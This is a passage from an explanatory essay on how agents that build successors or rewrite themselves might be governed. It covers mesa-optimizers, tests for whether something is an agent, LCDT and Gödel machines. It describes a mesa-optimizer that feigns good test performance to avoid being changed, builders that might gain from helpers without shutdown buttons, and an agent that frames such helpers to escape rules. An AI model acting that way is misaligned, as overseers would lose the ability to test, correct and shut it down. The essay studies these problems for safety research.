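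Doing nothing is harder to classify as influence. The definition compares the world in which an act happens with one in which it doesn't, so someone must first choose what to compare doing nothing with. Suppose A1 leaves the registers alone today. If the alternative is that A1 fills them today, waiting has changed what A1's later self will do, because it would otherwise have found the work finished. But if every act is compared with doing nothing, waiting does not change what the later self will do.

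### Likeness and descent

Tiling agents approve the construction of "highly similar agents", according to the abstract in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the online announcement of the 2013 paper. But similarity is a poor test of whether the builder has constructed anything, because it is what the builder is supposed to achieve. An agent with a barnacle has a different goal from its builder, and a machine without a shutdown button differs from a builder that has one. A strict rule that applied only to similar successors would exempt any successor that differed enough, even though the rule was meant to prevent differences.

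A builder can also have good reasons to want a helper unlike itself. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that builds houses wants help with the stairs. If the helper has the builder's whole goal, its problem is no smaller than the builder's. If it cares only about stairs, it may sacrifice the house to them. A useful helper has a smaller goal that still refers to the house. A rule that allows the looser criterion only for similar agents would exclude this helper.

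A test based on descent avoids the problem with similarity, because A0 descends from A1 whatever its goal is. But the test must settle whether A1's own later self counts as a descendant that A1 produces. If it does, every act produces a descendant, including leaving a note or doing nothing. If it doesn't, A1 can rewrite itself with a new goal and the rule about successors never applies.

Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that building a successor that shares one's goals is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same, because an agent's later self, like any successor, is part of its environment. An agent that isn't capable enough to reach its goal can make tools, build successor agents, or learn and grow over time. Each is worthwhile only if the result is more capable than what the agent started with, and the agent then needs some assurance that this greater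 capability will serve the original goal.

They do allow that, in practice, someone who constructs another agent faces the problem of giving it the right values more directly than someone who delegates to a future self. This is plausible, because a later self normally starts with the old goal and a new machine doesn't. But this is only a difference in where each usually starts, since an agent can copy its goal exactly into a new machine or lose sight of its goal over years of learning.

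*Understanding Trust* treats later selves and other agents the same way, but more formally. It divides an agent into *agent-moments*, each being the agent at a single decision. A persisting agent is a collection of moments that an observer groups into one identity. One moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications, so A1 might trust A0 if it can change only A0's search order, but not if it can also change A0's goal. The two moments don't have to belong to the same agent, and Demski and colleagues apply the definition to AI systems that trust other AI systems, people who trust AI systems, and AI systems that trust people.

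An agent can also fail to coordinate its own choices at different times. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 if it picks green both times, $5 if it picks red both times, and nothing for a mixture. The agent knows these payments throughout, and it follows an early version of updateless decision theory, which works out the best response to each situation separately. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red. Red is then worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it picks red. If it reasons this way on both turns, it gets $5 instead of $10, even though it has the same goal and the same program each time.

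### Whatever it chooses

The reliance definition starts from the builder's reasoning instead of the thing built. A builder that follows the Vingean principle has to reason about whatever its successor chooses. Demski's *Vingean Agency* describes a notion of agency with the same feature. Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't predict what she will do, but he expects it to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. If he knows she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude there is probably cheese on the left. He doesn't need a separate account of her beliefs, because he has no reason to think she is mistaken.

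In one respect, this is the most usable of the four definitions, because A1 can apply it without a theory of what agents are. A1 only has to check its own proof for a step about whatever some system chooses. The definition also suits a lenient rule, because A1 needs the looser criterion when it has to leave the choice to a helper. If A1 can predict the helper exactly, it can often prove that the helper will succeed without that criterion.

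Hiring usually counts as a construction on this definition. A comment under Demski's post gives the example of a car mechanic. Her customer expects her to open the bonnet and pick up a wrench, but can't say which repairs the car needs, and so relies on her judgement, whatever it turns out to be. Flagging this as a construction is a false alarm if the rule is about building things, but may be justified if the rule is about shutdown, since a mechanic hired by a machine can keep working after someone has switched the machine off.

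An agent relies on its own later choices in much the same way. *Embedded Agency* describes a driver who plans a route through a new city and leaves the details to a future self. Someone who writes the note "look at the puzzle again tomorrow" also relies on whatever their later self decides. If the note is "write 2 and 6", the writer can predict the result, provided the later self follows the instruction.

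Waiting sometimes deserves a check, even though it might seem absurd to classify it as construction. Suppose the register puzzle has no deadline, and A1 reasons that its later self can always write the numbers. If every later A1 reasons the same way, the registers stay at 0 forever. Demski and Garrabrant call this the *procrastination paradox*. Agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to avoid contradiction, but they may put a task off indefinitely. A strict rule that treated waiting as construction could require A1 to show that some later self will write the numbers.

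The definition's main weakness is that its answer depends on how much the builder can calculate. Demski points out that Alice's Vingean agency disappears if Bob comes to know more than she does, or can work out the consequences of his beliefs better than she can. Many cases fall between an Alice who knows everything Bob knows and an Alice whose behaviour is simple enough for Bob to predict completely. In these cases, each knows some things the other doesn't. Ants have little of this agency for Demski, because he already understands how they find the food in his house. But most of the time it takes less computation to think of them as simply finding food, and from that more naive point of view they have Vingean agency again.

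Suppose two builders, one faster than the other, assemble identical machines. Each machine solves sum-and-product puzzles but accepts only answers in which the smaller number comes first. The slower builder can't work out what its machine will write, so it reasons about every act the machine might choose. The faster builder simulates its machine on the register puzzle, sees that it will write 2 and 6, and checks the sum and the product. By the reliance definition, only the slower builder has constructed an agent. A strict rule about goals therefore doesn't apply to the faster builder's machine, even though that machine will still require the smaller number to come first in every later puzzle.

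A commenter on Demski's post doubts that this dependence on the observer is a problem for the concept of agency. Someone who could calculate every molecule's movement could predict, without using the concept of density, that a helium balloon will rise, but this doesn't discredit the concept. That seems right if the purpose is to explain behaviour. In a rule for action, however, dependence on the observer would mean that A1's computing power determines what A1 is allowed to build.

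An agent may also act for a reason that doesn't involve any chooser. A1 could publish a design for a $20 fee without considering what its readers will build. In the drug example, the AI system can foresee exactly what people will want afterwards, so its reason isn't that things will go well whatever they choose. Both acts introduce unchecked choices, but the reliance definition covers neither. As with the penalty for building new agents, an agent that would gain from avoiding the rule has a reason to look for such gaps.

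### Agents that nobody meant to build

A builder may also create an agent without planning to. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of machine translation, where it is easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the system directly. Demski and Garrabrant argue that if the problem is rich enough and the search powerful enough, the solution may itself be a program that pursues an objective intelligently. They point to evolution as a real case, which can be seen as a search for organisms that reproduce well and which produced organisms that want all sorts of things. No builder had a plan or a reason, so there is nothing to apply the reliance definition to.

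*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls the original search the *base optimizer* and an optimizer that it finds the *mesa-optimizer*. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A system whose behaviour merely happens to maximise something doesn't qualify. *Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) treats optimization as a type of Vingean agency, which would tie it to an observer's point of view. The two approaches could give different answers for a program whose internal search is so simple that the observer can predict every result.

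An optimizer found by a search need not share the objective of the base optimizer that found it. In *Embedded Agency*, a base optimizer whose objective is pizza may find an optimizer whose objective is kneading dough. The new objective has to help achieve the original one in the cases that the base optimizer checks, or the search would have rejected the program. It also has to make the problem easier, because a program that repeated the same search would be no use. The new objective is therefore likely to be a good rule of thumb for the original rather than a copy of it.

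In the register world, this could introduce a barnacle that nobody added. Suppose A1 wants a program for sum-and-product puzzles and tests millions of candidates on a thousand examples. In every example, the listed answer has the smaller number first. The winning program may look for a correct pair but also require the smaller number to come first. It gets a perfect score, so A1 doesn't notice the extra requirement until a puzzle needs the larger number first.

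The assembly definition correctly counts the search as construction, because the search has put together a new system that chooses, but this is clear only in hindsight. A1 needed the answer before running the search, when it knew only that it would get some program with a high score. Kinship helps even less, since the winning program may have little in common with A1 and descends from it only in the broad sense that A1 caused it. On the reliance definition, the search isn't a construction at all if A1 regards it as a calculation. A strict rule about inherited limits would then fail where it may be most needed, since Hubinger and colleagues warn that a base optimizer's safety properties may not carry over to a mesa-optimizer.

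A1 has a second chance to apply the rule when it decides whether to connect the winner to the registers. If A1 argues that the program will do no harm whatever it writes, the reliance definition covers the connection. But A1 may argue only that the program has done well on every test so far, as it might when choosing a thermometer. Good test results are weak evidence about a program that pursues its own objective. *Embedded Agency* describes a mesa-optimizer that becomes aware of the base optimizer and performs well during testing only so that the base optimizer will keep it.

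Longer testing can't generally settle the matter. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs of a fixed length L that should always print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some of these programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain about a random one by observation alone, a tester has to wait longer than the longest such delay. That delay is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Even if every other program of length L is an easy case, averaging over all of them divides the delay only by an exponential function of L, so the average waiting time also grows faster than any computable function.

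This result is about observing programs from outside, and A1 has other options. Under the single criterion, it can have the winner make suggestions and a verifier check them, so it doesn't matter whether the winner is an agent. But A1 also needs a proof that running the search is safe, because a candidate may do damage while A1 is still testing it.

A designer who keeps a separate rule could try to restrict searches to things that don't choose. The house-builder, for example, would search through stair designs instead of searching for a program that cares about stairs. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is enough, since a powerful optimizer that turns up in a search would have an incentive to act as an agent. The designer could instead apply the rule to every search through a space rich enough to contain agents. That would cover evolution-like searches and the puzzle search, but also many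 searches that return nothing more goal-directed than a lookup table. To limit the rule to searches that produce an agent, A1 would have to examine the resulting program and decide whether it is an agent.

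## Tests for whether something is an agent

A1 wouldn't have to settle such cases one by one if it had a test that took a description of a system and returned "agent" or "not an agent". A rule for construction could apply the test to everything A1 was about to make. But A1 must decide about A0 before A0 exists, so a test that requires watching the finished system comes too late, unless A1 has a safe substitute for watching it.

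Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent to use in such a test. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the disagreement back to the early days of the term. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings complained in 1995 that it had no universally accepted definition. The 2025 paper offers a practical vocabulary for AI systems that the technical literature calls agents, whether or not they have agency in a deeper sense. That vocabulary is little help to A1, which needs to know whether the thing it is building will go on making choices.

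### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup. An observer who takes the *design stance* expects the system to do what its designer meant it to do. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it would believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Roughly, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is useful for predicting it.

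*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the idea with a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has a network that plays well even without searching ahead. The one-line description "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description of this network, which would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

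A1 can take the intentional stance toward a machine that exists only as a plan, much as Deep Blue's programmers could expect their program to try to win. But Dennett's idea doesn't specify how useful the stance has to be before something counts as an agent. It also shares a weakness with the reliance definition, because a builder that can calculate a machine's every move has less need to describe the machine as wanting things.

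### Comparing two explanations of behaviour

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the observer describes it by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by the goal it pursues. The observer starts with even odds and a record of the system's inputs x and outputs y. Bayes' rule then gives

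P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

M_d is the probability that a device would produce these outputs, averaged over all the devices the observer considers. M_g is the corresponding average over goals, assuming that an agent with a given goal picks one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε.

The experiments use a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle can move up, down, left or right. Modelled as a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and the cell in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations with four responses each, and therefore 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) deterministic devices. Modelled as an agent, it has one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

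Suppose the triangle takes 20 steps to the right over open floor, and each step is the only best move toward the magenta balloon. If every value of ε is equally likely, an agent with this goal makes 20 best moves in a row with probability 1/21. The goal has a weight of 1/4, so M_g is at least 1/84. For devices, the probability of responding the same way to the same situation 20 times is 1/1,771. The odds in favour of an agent are therefore at least 21 to 1. A ball that someone rolled toward the balloon would leave the same record and get the same odds.

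The table gives the results Orseau and colleagues report. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the record's probability, so lower is better, and a one-point difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
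| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then another, if agents can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents can't switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

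These results mostly match common sense, including that something can take a poor route and still count as an agent. But the verdict on the path with two targets depends entirely on whether the observer has considered agents that change their minds. The observer's list of goals matters just as much. For example, the calculation couldn't have found that the triangle in the fourth row might be trying to avoid walls, because that goal wasn't on the list.

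In principle, the observer could consider every computable device and every computable goal, and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. But anyone can then redescribe an agent as a device by adding a general-purpose planner of fixed length, so the agent explanation can be better only by a fixed factor, however long the record becomes. Penalizing devices for their computing time reduces this problem, but Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, because agents aren't penalized for their planning. They suggest penalizing goals more heavily to compensate. That may be reasonable, but someone has to choose the penalties before using the test.

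A1's main difficulty is that it has no record of A0's behaviour. It could produce one by running A0 in a simulation, but that would mean switching A0 on before classifying it, which A1 wanted to avoid. The record would also cover only the simulated situations, and it would be misleading if A0 behaved well only during tests.

### Changing what an act does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper argues that a test for agency should not consider only what a system actually does, and gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour fits the goal of stopping the water, but the rock is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

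Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these numbers swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will start choosing left.

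To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues distinguish a variable, such as the mouse's position, from its *mechanism*, the rule for how the variable depends on others. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is the mouse's policy.

1. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which ones respond. The policy responds to the ice and to the location of the cheese.
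2. The experimenter then makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. The policy no longer responds to the location of the cheese, so it was responding because of what the choice could achieve. The choice therefore counts as a decision.
3. Finally, the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The policy no longer responds to the ice, so the mouse cares about its position only as a means. The cheese is what it wants for its own sake.

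Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally, and another is that the experimenter can impose any mechanism on any variable.

To run this experiment on paper, A1 can suppose that the registers have a fault that adds 1 to every number. An A0 that knew about the fault would write 1 and 5, so that the registers held 2 and 6. A device that always writes 2 and 6 would leave 3 and 7 in the registers and lose $1000. A1 can work out both results from the designs alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest using thought experiments and system architecture as evidence, which makes their test the most promising one for a builder.

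Kenton and colleagues' test gives some awkward results for a rule about construction, though. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat keeps working the same way, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat a trained AI policy the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally does not. They consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But when A1 is the creator, including the creator doesn't help A1 tell whether it is about to create another agent, since A1 was already an agent without the thermostat. If A1 leaves itself out, a Go-playing network with fixed weights doesn't count as an agent, and a strict rule about successors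 would not apply to it.

The procedure can also fail to distinguish agents that have the same goal. In one example, a person and a robot share a utility function, which violates an assumption of the proof, and the procedure attributes all their decisions to one agent. The same problem arises when a successor has exactly its builder's goal, so the procedure could correctly identify A0's decisions and still attribute them to A1.

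### Programs that no test can sort

A more careful test might fix some of these errors, but no test can be right about every program. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

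Nayebi's argument about catastrophic acts also applies to agents if the constructed program is changed to behave like the agent A0, instead of doing something catastrophic, when program P halts. A test that always recognised an agent's behaviour would then determine whether P halts.

The theorem does not cover definitions based on a program's internal structure, such as Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that an optimizer search through possible plans. A1 may be able to find the code for a search by reading the program, but no algorithm can decide in general whether that code will ever run. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a test could in principle check every state, but even one kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

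Yudkowsky and Herreshoff respond to Rice's theorem by arguing that a builder can keep to designs it understands. This choice helps with classification as well as with proofs. If A1 wants a tool that is clearly not an agent, it can build a multiplication table instead of a program that searches for products.

When the agent is a by-product, A1 can't avoid these difficult cases by choosing an easier design, because it isn't the one choosing. In the search for a program that solves sum-and-product puzzles, A1 chooses the tests but not the winning program's design. If A1 publishes a blueprint, strangers may change it before they build from it.

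### The choice of a frame

Even complete knowledge of a design may not settle whether the result is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any such judgement depends on a *reference frame*, a set of commitments someone must make beforehand. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each part of this definition requires a choice.

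The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a thermostat may or may not include the heater. Whether a system is the source of its acts depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model. Any behaviour fits some goal, because a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with all behaviour. Even a broken thermostat that always sets 20° behaves as if its goal were to set 20°. The observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A fixed policy that turns left at walls and goes straight elsewhere is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the policy.

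Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work, but the earlier papers support parts of it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the choice of variables. If an observer leaves a real decision out of the model, the procedure may label its effects as decisions instead. They also analyse a learning system with an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward from each. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, while a coarser but equally accurate model contains one.

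*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure identifies the mouse as an agent only if the model contains separate variables for mechanisms, even though the causal model is essentially the same without them. The paper avoids this problem by using ordinary causal models, and it measures goal-directedness on a continuous scale instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. A scale seems to describe borderline cases like thermostats better, but a separate rule for construction would then need a threshold on it.

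If Abel and colleagues are right, a classifier needs two inputs, a system and a frame, and someone has to supply the frame. Leaving this to A1 would be risky, because if A1 would gain from a helper without a shutdown button, it has a reason to describe the helper at a level of detail where no single part looks like an agent. A designer could fix the frame in advance, which would at least make the verdicts consistent, but a frame that works for thermostats and mice may work poorly for later machines.

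A test can be useful even if its result depends on the frame. Speed is also relative to a frame, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong once the test has a purpose. If the purpose is shutdown, for example, it makes sense to draw the boundary around whatever would keep working after someone presses the button. But Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing frames are defensible, and nobody has yet found a frame for agency as obvious as the road is for speed.

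### When a label changes a decision

In some decision theories, an agent's choices depend directly on what it labels an "agent". Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed one in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), meant to remove an AI system's incentive to deceive people. It modifies causal decision theory (CDT), which evaluates acts by their effects in a causal diagram. An LCDT agent (the L stands for "lonely") cuts the last link in every path from its current decision to any other agent's decision or to its own later decisions. It then plans as if nothing it did could affect what any agent decides. It predicts what the others will do using a *prior*, a fixed guess about its own act.

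A three-node diagram is enough to show what depends on the label. D is the agent's report, which can be true or false. H is an inspector's decision whether to pay the agent $20. U is the money the agent ends up with. Faking a report costs $1. The inspector pays with probability 0.9 after a false report and 0.2 after a true one. If each report has a prior probability of one half, the average probability of payment is 0.55.

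| | H is an ordinary mechanism | H is an agent's decision |
|---|---|---|
| False report | 0.9 × $20 − $1 = $17 | 0.55 × $20 − $1 = $10 |
| True report | 0.2 × $20 = $4 | 0.55 × $20 = $11 |
| Choice | False report | True report |

The inspector is the same in both columns, and relabelling one node is enough to make a lying agent honest. The true report's expected payment is $1 higher whatever the prior, because the prior affects both reports' expected payments equally.

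Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that LCDT's guarantees don't hold if the model doesn't mark agents correctly. Their example is a model that represents a person as a collection of small parts, none of which is an agent. LCDT would not stop an agent with this model from deceiving the person, since it would only be influencing the parts. This is the problem of frames again, but here it directly affects what the agent does.

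Correct labels have drawbacks too. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't expect the request to make any difference. For the same reason, it would see no point in building A0. Suppose the parts cost $1, and A1's prior gives building A0 a probability of one half. Whether A0 writes 2 and 6 is another agent's decision, so A1 expects the same chance of success whether or not it builds A0, and it chooses not to spend the dollar.

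Expecting decisions from a machine that nobody has built is strange, and a commenter on the post found a similar oddity. In the commenter's example, an LCDT agent can either remark on the weather or burn a person's kite. If it burns the kite, its model still predicts that the person will probably keep flying it. Another commenter imagines the person making all the right gestures with a rope attached to nothing. Hubinger accepts this consequence but argues that the agent can still learn an accurate model of the world, since it cuts the links only when it makes a decision. He also sees LCDT mainly as a way to simulate other systems safely, which doesn't require influencing anyone.

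The commenter who raised the kite example also worries that an LCDT agent might create other agents as a side effect. While adjusting a simulation, for example, it might turn a useful part that isn't an agent into one that is. LCDT removes a motive for building helpers on purpose, but the LCDT agent would have little reason to avoid creating them by accident, because it is indifferent to its influence on agents.

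### Tests that err on one side

Since no test is right about every program, a designer may choose which errors to accept. A *one-sided test* can raise false alarms but never misses an agent. For example, A1 could treat everything as an agent unless it has a proof to the contrary. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the test doesn't have to recognise every program that isn't an agent.

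Shimi and Hubinger take a similar approach to deception. They doubt that anyone can define it exactly, so they try to rule out a broader class of behaviour that includes it. To find agents, they suggest teaching an LCDT agent to imitate how people use the intentional stance, since people tend to see agents where there are none. That may work for thermostats and cars that won't start, but it seems less reliable for a goal-directed program hidden inside a translation system, where people may not suspect an agent.

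The procedure of Kenton and colleagues is also one-sided under weaker assumptions than their main proof requires. It finds every decision, with some false alarms, if four conditions hold:

- the model includes something that the agent is trying to influence;
- this matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour;
- the experimenter can change it in a way that alters the agent's best policy;
- the agent can respond to the change.

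These conditions are easy to meet with a mouse but harder to meet with a program whose goal nobody has thought of, because the experimenter won't know what to include in the model. The test would presumably also miss a program that hides its goal during the experiment.

False alarms can take up much of an overseer's time when constructions are rare. Suppose 10 of A1's next 10,000 acts construct an agent, and the test catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the others. The overseer then has about 510 acts to check, of which only about 2% are constructions. If each check takes an hour, the false alarms take about 500 hours, and an overseer who has just cleared 50 of them in a row may check the next act less carefully.

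An LCDT agent loses abilities when its model wrongly marks something as an agent. If the model marks the sensor that provides the LCDT agent's reward, the LCDT agent expects none of its actions to affect the reward and has no reason to prefer one to another. Such errors are more likely in coarse models. A commenter on the post points out that a single node may represent vases, conveyor belts and people together. To be safe, the designer would have to mark the whole node as an agent, and the LCDT agent could then no longer plan to move a vase. The same commenter thinks imperfect labels would still prevent some forms of manipulation, which is a reasonable case for using LCDT as one safeguard among several.

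Flagging too much is the safer error under a strict rule, and flagging too little is safer under a lenient one. A rule with both a strict and a lenient part would need two tests, and some acts would count as constructions under one test but not the other.

The most cautious one-sided test flags everything. With that test, A1 no longer has to classify its acts, but under the literal-copy rule it could no longer solve the register puzzle itself.

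## Treating construction as self-modification

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided the need to recognise agents by considering agents that modify themselves. A1 then checks whether an act changes its own program, instead of whether the act creates an agent. If the program occupies cells 1 to 4,000 of A1's memory, writing to cell 2,310 is a self-modification and writing 2 and 6 in the registers is not. A1 can tell these acts apart without a theory of agency.

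The test now depends on where an act has its effect rather than on what kind of thing it produces. A thermostat, a blueprint and a hired mathematician all lie outside cells 1 to 4,000, whether or not they are agents. Rice's theorem is also less of an obstacle, because a monitor can check the address of each write as it happens, much as an operating system stops one program from overwriting another.

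A1 can also study its own program in advance. It can keep a copy, compare it line by line with a proposed replacement, and try to prove how each version would behave. It can compare any change with the obvious default of leaving the program as it is.

Finally, an agent can replace itself in many cases where it would otherwise build a successor. If A1 only wants a better reasoner to work on the registers, it can become A0 instead of building A0 beside itself. A good theory of self-modification would then answer much of the original question.

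A theory that treats construction as self-modification needs a way to represent self-modification. One approach is to mark certain acts as changes to the agent's program, and another is to let every act choose the program that runs next.

### A machine that needs a proof to rewrite itself

The *Gödel machine*, which Schmidhuber describes in *Gödel Machines*, can rewrite all of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial software has two main parts. The problem solver, e(1), receives inputs from the environment and chooses outputs, and it can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for improvements in three steps:

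1. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment, the costs of computing and the machine's utility function.
2. It writes a candidate program called *switchprog* and tries to prove that running it now would give higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs switchprog, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or everything at once.

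Utility here is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. If the machine leaves its software as it is, the searcher keeps running and could still find improvements. Suppose one rewrite would bring in $100, while another hour of searching would cost $10 and turn up a rewrite worth $130. Leaving the software alone is then worth $120, so the machine can't prove the required theorem about the $100 rewrite. For this reason Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal, relative to what it can prove with the resources it has.

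The machine ignores any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber accepts this limit because he thinks humans couldn't do much without a proof either. This seems hasty, since people adopt many improvements after testing them. The machine has an advantage over Marcus Hutter's earlier designs, which also search for proofs. Their proof searchers are fixed, so they can never remove their own inefficiencies, which Schmidhuber says typically slow them by far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

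A self-modification is easy to recognise in this design because the machine rewrites its software by running switchprog. Its outward acts come from the problem solver, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remarked that the Gödel machine has no criterion for these acts. In the register world, e(1) might try 3 and 5 to see what happens and lose $1000 while the proof searcher is still determining whether to change a line of code. It might also direct a robot arm to assemble A0 without proving anything about A0.

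Proofs do eventually influence the Gödel machine's outward acts, since the machine replaces e(1) once it finds a provably better strategy. But such a proof applies to the new problem solver as a whole. If that solver goes on to build agents, the machine has shown that adopting the solver raises expected utility, not that each agent it builds is safe. The machine therefore needs a proof to rewrite itself, but not to build each new agent.

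### Soldering and pretending to solder

Demski and colleagues also label some acts as self-modifying in *Understanding Trust*, but they use the label in a proof about whether an agent with only one decision rule would ever have a reason to modify itself. If it wouldn't, its properties last without a rule to protect them.

In their model, a *policy* lists one act for each observation the agent might make. Each marked act comes with a list of the policy entries it changes, and has an unmarked *twin* that looks the same to any observer. If the marked act is a robot altering its own circuits with a soldering iron, the twin is the robot pretending to solder.

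Suppose a robot makes two observations, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. On Monday it can rest, solder or pretend to solder. On Tuesday it can write 2 and 6 in the registers or leave the zeros. Soldering alters the circuits so that the robot will write 2 and 6 on Tuesday, whatever its policy lists for that day.

The *effective policy* describes how the robot will behave once its modifications have taken effect. To find it, Demski and colleagues replace each marked act with its twin, apply the changes the marked act would have made, and repeat until no marked acts remain.

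| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Solder | Leave the zeros |
| Effective policy | Pretend to solder | Write 2 and 6 |

With either policy, the robot appears to solder on Monday and writes the numbers on Tuesday, so an observer would see the same behaviour.

The replacement must be repeated because one modification may force another. The model requires this process to end, and to produce the same policy whatever the order of replacements. The available acts must therefore be chosen to rule out endless loops of modifications and conflicting overwrites of the same entry. Every modification must also be certain to work, which is a demanding assumption for a robot that physically alters its own hardware.

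### Why the robot need not solder

The theorems concern *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. *Counterfactual mugging*, a standard puzzle, shows why this matters for self-modification. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

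Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows causal decision theory refuses. If this agent learned of the game before the toss, it would have a reason to modify itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent pays anyway, so it has no need to modify itself.

Theorem 1 turns this into a general result for UDT 1.1, the version that compares whole policies and picks the one with the highest expected utility. The theorem assumes only *policy fairness*, which means that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could have walked west, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

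The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that includes a self-modifying act, such as soldering on Monday.
2. Its effective policy includes no self-modifying acts, so working out the effective policy a second time changes nothing.
3. The original and the effective policy therefore have the same effective policy.
4. By policy fairness, they have the same expected utility.
5. Every self-modifying policy thus has an equally good alternative without self-modification, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

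The theorem allows ties, so the robot may still solder if it has no reason not to. Soldering can only force an act that was already available on Tuesday, so a modified robot never does anything the original couldn't have done. The theorem therefore doesn't cover one of the main reasons for an agent to rewrite itself, which is that its old program would never have found the answer.

Policy fairness excludes another good reason to solder. Suppose a trader will make a deal with the robot only after inspecting its circuits to make sure it has to pay. A robot that solders will pass the inspection and a robot that pretends will not, although both would pay. The trader is responding to the robot's circuits, which policy fairness doesn't allow.

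Demski and colleagues instead object that no decision in this proof relies on any other. The agent chooses its Monday and Tuesday actions together in one calculation, so it never has to trust its Tuesday self. Choosing every action at once is also unrealistic for all but very small agents. The robot has three options on Monday and two on Tuesday, so it has six policies. An agent with ten options for each of a hundred observations would have 10¹⁰⁰ policies.

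### Trusting Tuesday's choice

UDT 1.0, the version from the game with the red and green buttons, can fail to coordinate its own choices, so it sometimes has a reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1. Any theorem about UDT 1.0 must first exclude such failures.

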